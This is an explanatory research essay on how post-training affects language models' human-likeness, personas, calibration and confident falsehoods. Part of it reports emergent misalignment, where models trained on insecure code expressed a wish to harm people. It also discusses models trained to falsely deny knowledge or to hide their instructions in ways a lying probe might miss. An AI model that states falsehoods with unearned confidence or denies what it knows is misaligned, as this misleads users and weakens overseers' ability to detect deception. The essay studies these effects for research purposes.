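| Qwen3 14B | 13 / 86 | 21 / 3 | 0.96 / 0.78 |

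In these six pairs, post-training raised the perplexity of human messages in all five collections. It lowered similarity in 28 of 30 comparisons, but slightly raised it for the two Qwen2.5 models on MultiWOZ. The base models were imperfect too, with messages somewhat less predictable than human ones on Reddit and similarity scores of only 0.46 to 0.64 on DialOp.

Post-training also reduced variety. Among eight replies to the same Reddit thread, the effective number of different meanings was 6.2 to 6.5 for base models and 3.3 to 5.1 for post-trained ones.

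A low temperature would also reduce variety, by favoring the most common replies of the whole mixture (section 3), but one of the DialOp results is harder to explain by temperature. The simulated user had a private list of wishes for a trip, and the other speaker opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human and the base model both replied that they were fine. The post-trained model asked at once for places that were "COVID friendly" and had outdoor seating. Across the model families, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Few people talk like that, so post-training seems to have changed the kind of speaker the model imitates as well as how predictable its replies are.

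These tests measure how closely a model resembles human users, which isn't a goal for developers of assistants. They don't measure whether the voice left after training is accurate or suitably confident.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, give a broader account of that voice in *The Persona Selection Model*. They credit the idea to Andreas and several other writers. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, because training makes the Assistant more like that character.

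Some of the evidence comes from surprising side effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests also began to express a desire to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the prompts asked for insecure code, the same training did not have this effect, presumably because writing insecure code on request is little evidence of malice. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as a 19th-century author might.

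Other evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

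Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They consider the strict version, in which training works like Bayes' rule on a set of authors, somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, a user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. When the model continued the user's text, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Purely predicting the user's words would not explain this preference, and across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave both outcomes about the same probability.

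The Assistant's preferences may have influenced the other speaker's text, or the model may have preferences that belong to no character. Post-trained models also contain some internal features that their base models lack. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make models less like any character in the pretraining text, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

A critic objected, in discussion of the post, that the persona account could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained but well-meaning, so if models trained on such code had stayed harmless, the account could have "predicted" that too. The critic therefore wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

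One of the researchers behind the post replied that the code in the experiment didn't look like ordinary mistakes. The researcher estimated that about a sixth of the examples gave every user full access to a file without being asked to, and argued that the trained model should be compared with the model before training. Malicious replies were still rare after training, but more common than before. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

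The reply is right that a low base rate doesn't rule out an increase. If 0.1% of authors are malicious and they are ten times as likely as others to write such code, one example raises their weight to about 1%. But under Bayes' rule, thousands of examples would give nearly all the weight to whichever kind of author is most likely to write them, and that could be a careless programmer. Nobody has measured those rates in the pretraining text, so the account didn't predict the result in advance, and the critic is still right to ask for new predictions.

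### Raters who trust an assertive answer

Post-training could select an author who sounds too sure if the people who judge answers reward that tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether assertiveness affects people's judgment of facts. They had five models summarize news, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions about tone. Crowdworkers marked answers that contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 answers more carefully:

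| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The error rate the crowdworkers reported was more than half of the researchers' for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for authoritative ones. As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Only about 60 answers were checked per instruction, so some of the increase the researchers found may be due to chance. Cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew the purpose of the experiment and acknowledge that their judgments weren't strictly unbiased.

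Hosking and colleagues found that assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality. In a related test, refusing to answer lowered these ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

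In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same bias in post-training data. In four public preference datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters thus preferred plain statements to hedged or emphatically certain ones, and in direct comparisons they liked hedges least. The differences are small, and raters may have rejected some hedged answers for good reasons, such as poor content.

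The penalty was much clearer in a reward model, which learns from such preferences and then scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues used one to score differently worded replies about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. A language model trained to raise this score would learn to leave out hedges.

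People treat plain statements as confident. In another experiment, participants saw only the beginning of an answer and chose whether to rely on it. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time if it was plain or expressed certainty, and about 10% of the time if it was hedged.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known early measurement, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, is OpenAI's from 2023. It showed that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterward. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model. The base model was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

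Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of models on MMLU, using the token probabilities of all four options. The table compares the base model with the post-trained one in its usual chat format:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
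| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The training itself added an average of 0.13 to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 0.03.

The author-mixture account suggests one reason why post-training could improve accuracy but worsen calibration. In a base model, disagreement among authors spreads probability over several answers. If post-training selects a single author who is right 90% of the time and always answers a given question the same way, the model will assign a probability near 1 to each answer it gives. It will be more accurate than a typical mixture but overconfident by about ten percentage points. Other kinds of training that concentrate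 probability on one answer would have the same effect, so the measurements don't confirm this explanation.

Base models' good calibration doesn't extend to the confidence they state. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state a percentage for each option, the base models' calibration errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, and the post-trained models' from 0.41 to 0.71. A stated percentage is predicted text (section 1), so it doesn't have to match the model's token probabilities.

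Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that base models were also better calibrated than their post-trained versions on open-ended trivia questions. They examined the Olmo 2 models, whose developers published versions from each stage of post-training, and concluded that all the training methods harmed calibration. They then had each base model score the answers written by its post-trained version, using the average token probability as the confidence. On TriviaQA, this cut the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo 2 7B.

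The base models were far from calibrated on other questions. On a set of real Google searches, the calibration errors fell from between 0.44 and 0.56 but were still between 0.23 and 0.32.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the decline to developers' priorities. Training improves what developers measure, and they usually measure accuracy but not calibration.

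### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Models may state falsehoods confidently because they imitate authors who mostly write when they feel sure. Suppose that 10 of 100 people know the answer to a question. Half of those 10 reply with it, but only 1% of the other 90 write "I don't know". About 85% of the replies then assert an answer, although 90% of the people don't know it. A model that has learned this pattern but not the fact would usually assert a plausible answer.

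Kalai and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which falsehoods would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A test presents equal numbers of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the text, and random errors. To use a language model as a classifier, we call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The classifier can go wrong in two ways:

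1. It can accept errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors that it accepts is smaller than the total probability that the model gives to them.
2. It can reject valid statements. If the model is calibrated, the total probability of everything below the threshold is about the same in the model as in the text. The valid statements below it account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, because each has at most 1/|E|. The rest must belong to errors.

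Adding the two parts gives

error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the threshold. In the birthday example of section 1, the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are wrong. Every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong half the time. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random date is wrong.

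A program could avoid falsehoods without contradicting the theorem by looking up known facts and otherwise writing "I don't know", but it would predict text poorly, with a large δ. The theorem doesn't cover errors in the training text itself, such as the boiling point in section 1. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this framework had no separate notion of truth and counted anything the source text might contain as a fact.

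Kalai and colleagues attribute the falsehoods that remain after post-training to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

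They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5, an answer that is 60% likely to be right is worth 0.2 points on average. At a threshold of 0.9, the same answer is worth −3 points on average, so the model should write "I don't know", which scores 0.

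The two explanations are compatible because Kalai and colleagues explain why a model states falsehoods at all, while imitation explains why those falsehoods sound confident. Grading alone doesn't explain the confident tone, since "maybe it's Paris" usually earns the same point as "it's Paris". The tone is explained by the preference against hedges in the rater data.

The imitation and missing-facts explanations lead to different predictions. If developers rewrote the pretraining text so that authors hedged more but stated the same facts, false answers should sound less sure under the imitation explanation. Under the missing-facts explanation, there should be about as many wrong dates as before. If developers instead repeated rarely mentioned facts without changing the tone, Kalai and colleagues would expect fewer falsehoods, but under the imitation explanation the remaining ones should sound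 just as sure.

A third test would check where a model expresses doubt. A model that imitates human authors should write "I don't know" about things that people tend not to know. If its grading includes thresholds, it should learn to write this where its own chance of being right is low.

Existing evidence suggests that imitation isn't the main source of assistants' assertive tone. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their certainty, base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback produced more expressions of certainty than hedges. In the GPT-3 family, a version fine-tuned only on written examples still resembled the base model, which suggests that the shift came from reinforcement learning. But these counts leave out plain statements, which people also read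 as confident, and imitation may still explain many of those.

### When an overconfident answer is dishonest

Section 1 defined a model as honest when its own information supports both its statement and the confidence it expresses. Whether an overconfident answer meets this standard depends partly on what the answer is for. If a researcher asks a base model to continue a forum thread and it writes "100 °C, definitely", it has accurately predicted what a careless poster would write. The researcher wanted to know what people say, so the output does not mislead anyone about the physics. The same applies when a novelist asks an assistant to write dialogue for a boastful character.

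An assistant that gives the same answer, 100 °C, to a sincere question is presenting it as true. If its information favors 70 °C, the answer is dishonest under this definition, even if it imitates someone who sincerely believes it. If its information firmly supports 100 °C, it has made an honest mistake. An assistant might also invent a birthday and state it flatly while its probabilities are spread evenly over the calendar. It has no better date to offer, but it expresses more confidence than its information supports.

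This standard is hard to apply because post-training changes the token probabilities that might reveal a model's information. Tan and colleagues provide some evidence that a post-trained model still carries much of the information it needs to express suitable doubt. They trained a simple linear map from the post-trained model's final internal state to that of its base model, without using any correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, confidence scores computed through this map had a calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.17 for the model's own probabilities. The method also uses the base model's output layer, so this doesn't show that the assistant could use the information by itself.

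Asking which character is speaking doesn't settle whether a denial is honest either. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denial would be sincere.

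No character lies in the second case, but the user is just as misled. Under the definition used here, the denial is dishonest in both cases because the model has the information. An assistant would fail in the same way if it answered a medical question as a confident but ignorant author when it could have answered as a doctor.

Marks and colleagues recommend that developers who want an assistant to keep its instructions secret train it to say that it can't reveal them, not that it has none. They predict that training on the false denial would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. But a model might instead learn to switch to a character who believes the denial. The Assistant might then become no more willing to lie, and a probe trained to detect lying characters could miss the false denial.
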